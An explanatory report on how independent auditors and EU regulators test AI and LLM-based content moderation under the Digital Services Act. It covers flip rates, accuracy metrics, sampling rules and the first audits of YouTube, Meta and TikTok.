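# External audit and regulator testing of AI-driven content moderation

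## What has to be tested when an AI system moderates content

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and accounts may stay on an online service. Social networks, video sites, marketplaces and forums all do it, because the law requires them to act against illegal material and because they have their own rules. Those rules are long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 words of policy at the social network Bluesky, 9,400 at X, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

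Human reviewers cannot read everything, so platforms use AI moderators, automated systems that decide, or help to decide, what happens to a post or account. Until recently, an AI moderator was usually a trained classifier, a program that learns from thousands of labelled examples. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can instead read the written policy together with the post and judge whether the post breaks it. An LLM can take in context that a classifier misses, but it can also give different answers about the same post, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the rules apply equally to everybody.

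### One post on its way through

Suppose a user replies to a news story about a closed swimming pool by posting a photo of the town hall with the words "somebody should burn this place down". The post may be a threat, but it is more likely exasperation.

Before the post appears, an upload filter compares the photo with digital fingerprints of images the platform has already banned, and scans the text for listed words. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that such tools catch exact matches but miss content that has been slightly altered. Nothing matches here, so the post goes on to a classifier, which gives it a score of, say, 0.62 for "threat of violence" on a scale from 0 to 1. The score has no effect until the platform sets thresholds. If the platform removes everything above 0.95 and leaves up everything below 0.30, the town-hall post falls in between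 and needs a closer look. Setting the thresholds is a policy choice, even if they are stored in a configuration file, because lowering the upper one would catch more threats but also take down more jokes.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive, so platforms tend to reserve LLMs for a closer look at the grey area that smaller models handle badly. The LLM receives a prompt containing the policy, the post and perhaps the surrounding thread, and returns a decision with a reason. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this policy-as-prompt. Changing a rule now means editing the prompt, whereas in the older pipeline annotators labelled examples according to the guidelines and a model learned from those labels, so a new rule required new labels and retraining.

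If the case is still doubtful, it goes to a human reviewer, who may get an LLM's summary of the thread. If the reviewer removes the post, in the EU the platform must tell the user why, and the user can appeal to the platform or to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, as the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* explains.

Each stage limits which cases reach the next. A test of the LLM alone would miss every real threat that the classifier scored at 0.20 and left up, and a study of appeals covers only the people who appealed. An examiner has to decide early whether the finding will cover one component or the whole chain.

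### How far language models have taken over

Meta is the best-documented case. According to the American public radio station WYSU (2025), the company wrote in spring 2025 that LLMs were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", and that it used them to remove posts from the review queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rules. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described these systems as built on LLMs. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

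LLMs had already taken over half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers, according to Financial Times reporting in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Meta says that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees who spoke to the Guardian described wrongful removals, trouble with nuance (particularly outside English) and teams too small to fix the problems. Both accounts could be true, because the 13% is an average from Meta's own tests, and an average over all rules and languages can improve while decisions in one language get worse.

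At Bluesky, a commercial classifier service called Hive automatically applies labels such as pornography and self-harm, while human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". Cost need not prevent such a network from using LLMs. Majumdar and colleagues ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4, on Bluesky posts with the full policy in the prompt, and it processed about 49 posts with images a minute. Their count of all Bluesky posts from March to December 2025 averages very roughly 2,600 a minute, so about fifty copies of their set-up could handle the average volume, though they did not test it on live traffic.

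Nobody has yet settled how to check AI moderation systems. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has had early, confidential access to Meta's LLM-based enforcement. In March, its co-chairs asked for regular audits and for test results to be published (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). In October, the Board was still asking the public to recommend ways to test and audit these systems (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

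### Why the same post can get two answers

An LLM writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software follows the model's probabilities, so if "remove" has a probability of 0.7 and "keep" 0.3, about three runs in ten will keep the post. The flip rate, the probability that two runs of the same moderator on the same post give different decisions, is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the post should come down every time. In practice the answers can still differ, because the way the provider's servers group requests and round numbers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

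Measurements of how often models change their verdicts between repeated runs vary a good deal. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict. All runs agreed on around a third of the questions, while on 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of runs differed from the majority. The design raises the average, since Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between runs, and one of the models tended to favour whichever answer came first. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether models refuse harmful requests, and reports flip rates of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1 for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

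Neither task is moderation, but *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) comes closer. Seven LLMs labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, three times under each of 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model answered both questions together, in which order, and whether it had to state its confidence. The labels were reliable across reruns but sensitive to the task design, so the prompt may be a larger problem than chance.

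In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether rewording a safety policy changes how LLMs apply it. Each LLM read the policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then ruled the conduct safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for instance by moving the exceptions into their own section at the front, and had three annotators certify that the old and new versions were equivalent. After subtracting the noise from plain reruns, they found that rewording still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts. Loosening the policy itself flipped 32% to 71%, almost all in the expected direction, so the models were plainly using the text. The four models in the main test were small and cheap. A much stronger one, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra flips from rewording, which suggests that this weakness shrinks as models improve.

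Platforms also replace the model itself, and some decisions will then change even if the public rules stay the same. Meta had reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation before it told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. When Gemma 4 and another open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, were given the same full policy and posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the two models usually chose the same label, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

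Testing also has to cover how much context the moderator sees. A moderator can recognise the town-hall post as a grumble if it sees the story about the swimming pool, but if it sees only the reply, it has to judge the words about burning on their own.

### Cases with no undisputed answer

To judge whether a decision is wrong, an examiner has to compare it with a reference label, which is the decision taken as correct and is usually the verdict of expert reviewers. The label is specific to a particular rulebook, because the same expression can be acceptable on one platform and forbidden on another, as *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) notes of moderation in general. Careful people disagree even when they apply the same rulebook.

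Majumdar and colleagues show how much agreement between human annotators depends on the posts. Two of them independently labelled all 4,000 posts in their benchmark, and a third settled the disagreements. None of the three was an expert moderator. The two labellers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Later, two of the team looked only at posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had labelled differently and judged which model had decided better, and kappa fell to 0.27. One such post was a crude sexual insult to Christ, which Gemma 4 labelled intolerance and Qwen 3.5 labelled rude. One annotator accepted both labels and the other preferred Gemma's. When the choice was between "rude" and "safe", the two annotators agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

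High agreement over a whole sample is thus due in large part to easy posts. On hard posts, an "error rate" partly measures how often the moderator disagrees with the particular people who labelled them. Reddit's volunteer moderators also disagree with one another. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) found in *The Gray Area* that an LLM matched the decisions of experienced moderators more often than those of novices, but was poor at detecting subtle trolling.

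Testing can still produce some findings when cases are contested. Weng and colleagues sorted their material by whether human labels changed between a strict and a lenient reading, and treated instability on the ambiguous items as possibly legitimate. Under a policy with exactly the same meaning, between 18% and 43% of the flips were on clear items, so ambiguity does not excuse them.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

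Most people who ask whether moderation works are thinking of accuracy, meaning how often its decisions match reference labels. The percentage alone can mislead badly. If 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, a moderator that catches 8,000 of them and wrongly removes 9,900 other posts is 98.8% accurate, even though more than half of its removals are wrong.

| | Broke the rule | Did not break it | Total |
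|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 8,000 | 9,900 | 17,900 |
| Left up | 2,000 | 980,100 | 982,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The moderator decided 988,100 posts correctly, an accuracy of 98.8%. A moderator that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 99.0%. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator caught, which was 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of removed posts that did break the rule, which was 8,000 of 17,900, or about 45%. More than half of the removed posts were therefore harmless, although the moderator removed only 1% of all harmless posts.

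Precision sinks this low because violations are rare. If half of all posts broke the rule, a moderator with the same error rates would have a precision of nearly 99%. So the result of a test can depend on the make-up of its sample. In the Bluesky benchmark, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.88 on posts that the platform had already labelled and 0.55 on a random sample. On the random sample, Bluesky's own system labelled nothing wrongly (a precision of 1.00) but missed most of the posts that the annotators judged unsafe (a recall of 0.12). That recall figure is rough because the sample of 1,000 posts contained only about 27 unsafe ones.

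A repeatable moderator decides the same post the same way each time, but its decisions can still be wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave small open-weight models items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful, and had the models always pick the most likely answer. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. These error rates hardly changed across three random seeds, so the models were repeatable and often wrong. Error rates can also stay the same when individual decisions change. On a second run, the moderator in the table might again remove 9,900 harmless posts, but a different 9,900. Every figure in the table would stay the same, yet thousands of users would get the opposite decision.

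Equal treatment concerns different posts that the rule should treat alike, such as the same insult aimed at two religions or the same joke in two languages. Earlier research that Kath and colleagues review found that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless statements merely because they mention a minority group. A moderator with this fault may repeat it on every run and so pass any test of repeatability. It may also score well on accuracy, because if one post in a thousand is of this kind, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

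A moderation system is stable over time if its decisions do not drift without explanation. Drift is a change in decisions caused by a new model, prompt, threshold or policy. A new rule should change decisions, but changes that nobody intended or noticed are a problem. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same moderation policy in two styles, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, and tested both on playlist requests to a music service. Average accuracy was almost identical (0.7890 and 0.7897), but the two prompts led to different decisions on some of the same requests. An employee who tidies up a prompt may therefore change outcomes for individual users with little effect on average accuracy.

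The way people label reference samples can also change over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. An examiner comparing accuracy figures from two years needs to know that the reference labels meant the same thing in both.

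### Who examines, and under what law

Most outside testing is based on the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation. It sets basic duties for online platforms in general, which national authorities enforce, and much heavier duties for very large platforms and search engines. Peers (2026) outlines the system in *Digital Services Act*. The European Commission designates a service as very large when about 10% of the EU population, or 45 million people, uses it monthly. The list includes services of Meta, Google, X, TikTok and Booking.com, and in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT. These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning society-wide dangers such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. They must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators.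 A breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and a company that ignores a decision can face further daily penalties. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments.

Four kinds of examiner test AI moderation systems, and they differ mainly in what they can see. A paid auditor is an independent firm that the platform hires for its yearly DSA audit, and it can question staff and inspect systems. A regulator, meaning the Commission or a national authority, can demand information and impose penalties. A vetted researcher has approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national supervisor of the DSA, to receive non-public platform data for a stated project. Everyone else is an outsider with black-box access at best, meaning they can send inputs and see the decisions but not the system that produces them.

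Outsiders can still find a good deal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how AI companies' models handle social and political topics. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The treatment of topics also changed over time without documentation, and the researchers could not tell whether a given change came from a new policy, a system update or chance. An examiner with access to the company's records could look this up if the company logs every prompt edit, as Palla and colleagues recommend.

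## The EU's rules for yearly independent audits

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires yearly audits of very large platforms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), in force since February 2024, supplements it with detailed rules for the audits. Together they give auditors wide powers to test AI moderators but seldom require them to use these powers.

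The audit covers all the duties in Chapter III of the DSA, from complaint procedures to advertising, and any commitments the platform has made under codes of conduct. According to KPMG, new codes on hate speech and disinformation have widened the scope. The most important articles for AI moderation are 14, 15, 34 and 35. They require a platform to explain its rules and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately, to report on its moderation, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, so the report does not have to include one on the AI moderation system as a whole.

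### Hiring the auditor

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, Article 37 excludes any firm that in the previous 12 months sold the platform other services related to the audited matters, and the firm must promise not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. The fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must check these conditions before it hires an auditor.

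The recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, extend the ban on other services to one-off tests of a platform's content moderation systems. A firm that measured the accuracy of an AI moderator for Meta in spring could not audit Meta's moderation that autumn. Ordinary financial audits do not disqualify a firm.

Few firms meet all the conditions. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, points out that the auditor needs expertise in risk management, technology and the societal risks that the DSA covers. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out at least 16 of the first 19 audits, and many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms. The Delegated Regulation allows several organisations to share an audit and pool their expertise, as long as each is independent. An accounting firm could therefore bring in a laboratory that specialises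 in testing language models.

In each audit after the first, auditors must check whether the platform followed Article 37 during the previous one. If the same firm did both, it is partly reviewing its own earlier audit and must explain in its report how it stayed objective.

### What the platform must hand over

Before the work starts, the company and its auditor sign an agreement that lists every duty to be audited, the timetable, the procedure for requesting data and how disputes will be settled. The auditor attaches this agreement to the final report.

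Article 5 of the Delegated Regulation also requires the platform to describe its internal controls, which are the processes and checks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The platform must supply its benchmarks, meaning its own definitions or targets for vague legal duties, and "all present and historical measurements" of the related indicators. If it checks its AI moderator's accuracy every month, the auditor should receive every result and can look for drift before running any tests. The platform must also explain its relevant algorithmic systems and how they interact. For the town-hall post, these would include the upload filter, the classifier, the thresholds and the LLM's prompt.

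During the audit, the platform must give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its staff, premises, IT systems and testing environments. Under the recitals, the platform should also provide people who can operate a test environment and answer questions. Access extends to contractors, so the auditor can ask for the guidance an outsourcing company gives its human moderators.

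A testing environment is useful only if the moderator inside it behaves like the one that handles real posts. For example, a copy that runs at temperature 0 would make a live version at temperature 1 look more repeatable than it is. Under the Delegated Regulation, an error or omission in the testing environment counts as a misstatement, just like a false figure in a document, even if the platform did not intend it.

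### Estimating the risk of a wrong conclusion

The auditor must reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. Article 9 therefore requires the auditor to analyse, before any other work, how it could misjudge compliance with each duty.

Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service and the duty. For example, it is higher if many users are minors or if a moderator has to recognise sarcasm in 24 languages. Control risk is the risk that the platform's internal controls fail to prevent a misstatement or to find and correct it. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor also misses it.

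Financial auditors often treat the three as probabilities and multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The Delegated Regulation follows the same logic as this formula but does not prescribe it. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a platform's moderation. The auditor puts inherent risk at 80%, because the LLM is new, and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the auditor finds that the platform's controls are worthless, control risk rises to 100% and the limit for detection risk falls to 6.25%. The auditor then has to do more testing to reach the same assurance. In practice, these percentages are rough judgements, and a platform with poor controls may also be harder to test.

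The recitals apply this reasoning to chat functions and recommender systems that use language models. The auditor should first assess the platform's controls and, if these are weak, incomplete or inconclusive, combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments. The examples do not include LLM moderators, but other recitals call for particular care in auditing content moderation systems and for methods suited to generative models.

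### When the auditor has to test the AI moderator

Article 10(5) distinguishes between tests and substantive analytical procedures. A test is a measurement, experiment or other check. In a substantive analytical procedure, the auditor draws conclusions from information such as logs, records and technical documents. The minimum requirements are as follows:

| | Analysis of information | Tests |
|---|---|---|
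| Internal controls | Always | Always |
| Compliance with the duty itself, including the algorithmic systems involved | Always | Only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary |

An auditor could therefore sign off after confirming that the platform reviews a weekly sample of its AI moderator's decisions, checking that staff carry out the review, and reading the logs, without testing the moderator on any posts.

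How much this matters depends on what counts as a reasonable doubt. Under Article 10(4), doubts can come from the auditor's own professional scepticism, events during the audit or outside indications. The outside indications include guidance from the Commission and reports by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, would add the opening of an official investigation and substantial feedback from outside groups. Writing about recommender systems, he asks how an auditor could have no doubts given the research, press coverage and whistleblower accounts. By that standard, Meta employees' complaints about wrongful removals give Meta's auditor a reason to test.

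Holznagel also stresses that Article 10(5) lists what an audit must include "at least", so an auditor may run tests even when it has no doubts. The recitals go further and state that methods for auditing algorithmic systems "should include tests". But recitals only help interpret a law and do not create duties, so an auditor who has no doubts and runs no tests can still cite the article's wording.

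The Delegated Regulation can be read more strictly. It defines an internal control as any measure a platform maintains "to monitor and ensure" its compliance, and the recitals accept that an algorithmic system can be part of such controls. If a platform relies on an AI moderator to meet its duty to reduce the spread of illegal content, the moderator is arguably a control itself, and the auditor would then always have to test it.

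### What an ambitious auditor could do

A platform might switch from a classifier to an LLM for hate-speech decisions in the middle of the year, and the auditor might then decide that tests are necessary.

The auditor could begin by requesting the decision logs and the documentation of every update, including old versions of the prompt, and then check the platform's accuracy figures. The recitals allow auditors to "independently reproduce and assess" such figures, so the auditor could draw a fresh sample and have independent experts label it. Article 42 of the DSA requires very large platforms to publish accuracy indicators for automated moderation in each official EU language, and Article 10(6) of the Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to assess whether published information of this kind contains material errors or omissions.

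The auditor could run each post through the LLM twenty times in a sandbox, a test environment separate from the live service, and calculate the flip rate. The recitals also mention adversarial testing, which here could mean misspelling a slur or hiding it in a joke to see whether the moderator still catches it. They also allow tests on the live system and data scraping, the automated collection of material from the site. Scraping would help the auditor find violations that the moderator left up, which a log of removals would not include.

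If the platform presents its LLM as a measure that reduces systemic risks, the auditor would also have to compare the old system with the new one. Article 14 of the Delegated Regulation requires an analysis of whether such measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and this must include how the platform addressed the risks before and after it introduced the measures.

Money and time are probably the tighter limits. The platform is not allowed to influence which methods the auditor chooses, but it does negotiate the timetable and resources with the auditor. A firm that has agreed to audit dozens of duties on a modest budget will struggle to pay for thousands of expert labels.

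Auditors' professional habits may also be an obstacle. Most auditors in the first round followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) argue that its techniques suit systems that stay the same unless somebody deliberately changes them, because they check a control at one moment. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, some platforms asked for a "point in time" audit during the consultation on the Delegated Regulation, but the final text requires each audit to cover the whole period since the previous one. ISAE 3000 does not rule out such coverage. For example, its techniques include re-performance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure, and this could be applied to moderation decisions from every month of the year.

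### Samples and their justification

No auditor can review every decision of a large platform, so much of the evidence has to come from samples. Article 12 requires the auditor to use a representative sample and to choose its size and method without interference from the platform. The auditor must consider, where appropriate, changes to the service during the year, relevant features of the algorithms and concerns about particular groups, such as minors and minorities.

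For the platform that switched to an LLM mid-year, the auditor would need decisions from before and after the switch, so a sample from December alone would not be enough. The auditor also has good reason to sample each language separately, since the article mentions "relevant characteristics or partitions" of the data.

The audit report must justify the sample size and the sampling method. The recitals suggest that the auditor either sample from the different groups that personalisation creates, or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable. A stated margin of error would let outsiders see whether a finding of, say, 4% wrongful removals could really be 1% or 9%. But the Delegated Regulation sets no minimum sample size or maximum margin of error.

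The rules also leave open how many errors are too many. Article 10(2) requires the auditor to set a materiality threshold, in words or numbers, beyond which errors would affect the conclusion. One auditor could decide in advance that a flip rate above 5% on clear cases is material, while another could write that errors must not be "significant". Zornetta criticises the lack of a common standard because it leaves the decision to each firm's professional judgement.

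### One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative

Under Article 8, the auditor's conclusion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative. "Positive with comments" still means the platform complied. The auditor may use it to remark on the platform's benchmarks or to recommend improvements that would not change the conclusion.

The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion on the DSA duties, and a single negative conclusion makes that opinion negative. A platform that complied with 79 of 80 duties and failed the last because a transparency report lacked some figures would get a negative opinion, and so could a platform with a badly biased AI moderator. To learn about a platform's moderation, readers have to check the conclusions on the individual duties.

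The rules also cover failures that lasted only part of the year. If a careless prompt edit caused the moderator to remove harmless posts in Polish for six weeks, and the auditor judges that the platform broke a duty during that time, the report must document the breach. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why, and some auditors have withheld conclusions because they lacked that assurance.

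### Publication and the platform's reply

The platform sends the finished report to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where it is established. Unless the overall opinion is simply positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the platform must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The auditor cannot force the platform to act, but regulators can use the report as evidence when they enforce the rules.

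The platform must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information and details that would endanger users, public security or the security of the service, but the authorities still receive the full version. The European Commission expects platforms to black out these passages visibly and justify each redaction, and warns that unjustified redactions may break the law.

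These exceptions matter for AI moderation because the results of the auditor's tests belong in an annex to the report. A platform could plausibly argue that publishing its exact thresholds, or the misspellings that got past its AI moderator, would help people evade moderation, but that argument would be harder to make about sample sizes.

The public also learns of problems late. The first audits at Meta, YouTube and TikTok covered August 2023 to June 2024, and the reports came out in the last quarter of 2024. A fault from the start of the period could become public more than a year after it occurred, and by then the platform might have replaced the moderation model.

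### Who decides what compliance means

Many DSA duties contain words such as "timely" or "frequently" without giving a number. To judge compliance, the auditor therefore needs audit criteria, the standards for assessing the platform's conduct. The Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to define these criteria using information from the platform, including its benchmarks. For example, Holznagel found in Facebook's first audit report that the platform defines "timely" decisions on user complaints as those made within 72 hours. If the auditor adopts this benchmark, the audit can establish whether Facebook met it, but not whether 72 hours is fast enough under the DSA.

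In the consultation, audit firms told the Commission that it would be difficult to set criteria without benchmarks from the platforms or third parties. If each firm set its own criteria, two firms could reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct. An auditor who writes the standard and then applies it may also look less independent. Because many of the duties were new, firms had no settled interpretation to rely on.

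The comparability argument is weaker than it seems. A fixed benchmark makes it easier to compare a platform's results from year to year, but not necessarily with those of other platforms. If one platform allows itself 72 hours and another allows itself two weeks, both can receive positive conclusions for meeting different standards.

Holznagel's more basic objection is that Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the DSA, but an auditor who adopts the platform's definitions assesses compliance with the platform's reading of it. Zornetta quotes a blunter criticism by Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, who wrote that platforms get to supply the "answer key" for their own homework. Holznagel thinks the reference to benchmarks can only mean that auditors should use compatible metrics. In his view, they should still interpret the law themselves, even if they disagree with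 one another, as courts of first instance do, because such disagreement helps to work out what the law requires.

Article 37 supports Holznagel's view, and a delegated regulation can supplement the DSA but cannot override it. But one recital states that when a platform complies according to its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks about those benchmarks, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Taken literally, this means that a lax benchmark can never lead to a negative conclusion.

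When a platform moderates with AI, the choice of benchmark can decide the audit's result. Suppose a platform's target is for its LLM to agree with its own reviewers on 95% of posts across all languages combined. Agreement is 96% in the large languages, which make up 98% of posts, and 60% in Maltese, which makes up the other 2%. Overall agreement is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 95.3%, so the platform meets its target. An auditor who only checks the benchmark would report a positive conclusion without considering whether 60% agreement in Maltese is compatible with Article 14 of the DSA, which requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively.

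Third-party criteria, which some respondents to the consultation proposed, would avoid both problems. Article 44 of the DSA already tells the Commission to support voluntary standards for the audits. Solarova and colleagues caution that too much standardisation could produce rigid rules that don't suit the variety of platforms or the pace at which their algorithms change. But a fairly modest standard for AI moderators could require every auditor to report the flip rate, and precision and recall for each language, and leave regulators and courts to decide which values are acceptable.

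## How accounting firms audited moderation at Meta, YouTube and TikTok

In the first round of audits, EY examined Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and KPMG examined TikTok. Both firms looked mainly at whether the platforms had suitable procedures and followed them. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) describes EY's work on each duty. For Articles 14 to 17, which cover much of content moderation, it lists interviews, policies, dashboards and records of past decisions, but no test in which EY gave posts to a moderation model and checked its output.

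### Five ways to gather evidence

All four audits followed the assurance standard ISAE 3000. Solarova and colleagues describe five techniques that auditors using this standard take over from financial auditing:

| Technique | What the auditor does | How it could apply to moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records, code or settings | Read the dashboard that tracks a model's performance |
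| Observation | Watches someone carry out a procedure | Sit beside a reviewer who is handling appeals |
| Inquiry | Questions people inside or outside the company | Ask managers whether the process has changed |
| Confirmation | Obtains evidence directly from a third party | Ask a dispute settlement body how often it overruled the platform |
| Re-performance | Repeats a procedure independently | Decide a sample of past cases again |

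These techniques work well on a control that behaves the same way every time. For example, Article 16(4) of the DSA requires a platform to confirm that it has received a notice (a report of allegedly illegal content). EY inspected the settings of YouTube's automatic reply and checked that a sample notice triggered it. As long as the settings stay the same, testing more notices would add little evidence.

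One case is not enough to test an LLM moderator. The decision on the town-hall post had a flip rate of 42%, so if an auditor re-performed it once, a different answer would not mean that the system had malfunctioned, and the same answer would be little evidence that it worked. The auditor would have to run the post many times and decide in advance how much disagreement to accept, since ISAE 3000 sets no limit.

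Inquiry can also miss changes that managers don't consider significant. For nearly every duty, EY asked Google's managers whether anything significant had changed between its walkthrough of the process and the end of the audit period, and the managers said no. They could honestly have given that answer even if someone had made a small edit to a prompt that altered some moderation decisions.

Solarova and colleagues object that these techniques check a control at only one moment. This is slightly too harsh on the YouTube audit, because EY also inspected performance records for the whole audit period. But EY began collecting evidence on 20 February 2024, almost six months after the period started, so it relied on Google's records for the early months.

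### What a sample of 25 can show

EY treated an error rate above 5% as material. It also failed any control that worked for less than 95% of the 278-day audit period, so a fault lasting up to 13 days could pass unless EY considered it serious for other reasons.

EY sampled at least 25 items from populations of more than 250. If it relied on a single control, or tested compliance directly without relying on controls, it either expanded the sample, for example to 60, or carried out additional procedures. If a sample of 25 contained one apparently random error, it tested at least 15 more items.

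If 5% of all decisions are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, chance of containing no errors. A clean sample of 25 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 11%. A clean sample of 60 lowers that limit to 4.9%, just below EY's threshold. EY used the smaller samples when it also had evidence from other controls or tests. That is reasonable if the evidence is independent, but two dashboards that rely on the same faulty reference labels will share the errors those labels cause.

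Twenty-five decisions are also only about one for each official EU language, so they could not show that a moderator does badly in Maltese.

EY's wording for Article 14 also does not specify whether the 5% is a share of all posts or of removed posts. The hypothetical moderator described earlier misjudged 1.2% of all posts, which is well below the threshold, but about 55% of the posts it removed.

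### The moderation duties one by one

Article 14(4) requires platforms to apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. YouTube's benchmark was that it bases decisions on non-arbitrary, objective policies. This covers the policies but not how they are applied, so a platform could meet it while applying a fair policy badly.

EY reached a positive conclusion after interviewing managers, reading YouTube's systemic risk assessment and relying on its own work under the other moderation articles. It also inspected the documentation, dashboards and reports of one content moderation system, which it did not name. It found that Google had monitored the system throughout the period and that the model's performance had not changed significantly, judged by thresholds set in advance. Google also had a process for investigating anomalies, and its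 policies required different people to approve and implement changes.

Those checks could detect drift large enough to cross the thresholds, which EY did not publish. They would miss a constant bias against one group, as well as changes to individual decisions that cancel out in the average.

Article 15 requires transparency reports about moderation, including error rates for automated tools. EY compared the figures in YouTube's reports with an internal dashboard and inspected the records of Google's validation checks. It again reached a positive conclusion. These checks can show that Google copied its figures correctly, but not that the reviewers whose labels were used to calculate the error rates had labelled the posts correctly.

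Meta (2024) said its first audit reached five partly negative conclusions, three of them about transparency reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*, neither Facebook nor Instagram had accurately reported how many accounts it had suspended over illegal content.

EY came closest to examining individual moderation decisions in its audit of Article 16, which covers notices. It took a sample of notices, read Google's documentation for each and concluded that YouTube had decided them in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It also checked that YouTube told the people who sent notices about any use of automation. EY does not report having independent experts decide the same cases.

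EY's conclusion was positive with comments because it recommended that YouTube keep evidence of the date of each decision. If dates were missing for some notices, it is hard to see how EY could have confirmed that those decisions were timely.

Article 17 requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict content or an account. EY inspected the code settings of the system that generates these statements, checked a sample statement and reached a positive conclusion. However, Google had excluded YouTube comments from this duty, arguing that they are a minor and ancillary feature and that explaining every removal would be disproportionately burdensome. EY accepted the exclusion, so the audit did not cover whether YouTube gives reasons when an AI moderator deletes a comment.

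Under Article 20, users can complain about moderation decisions, and platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round of audits, in which about 90% of the platforms received a fully positive conclusion on this rule. Auditors can check compliance fairly easily because staff lists and case records show whether a person took part. It is much harder to establish whether that person thought about the case or simply approved the LLM's suggestion. An auditor could test this by planting wrong suggestions and counting how many the reviewers correct.

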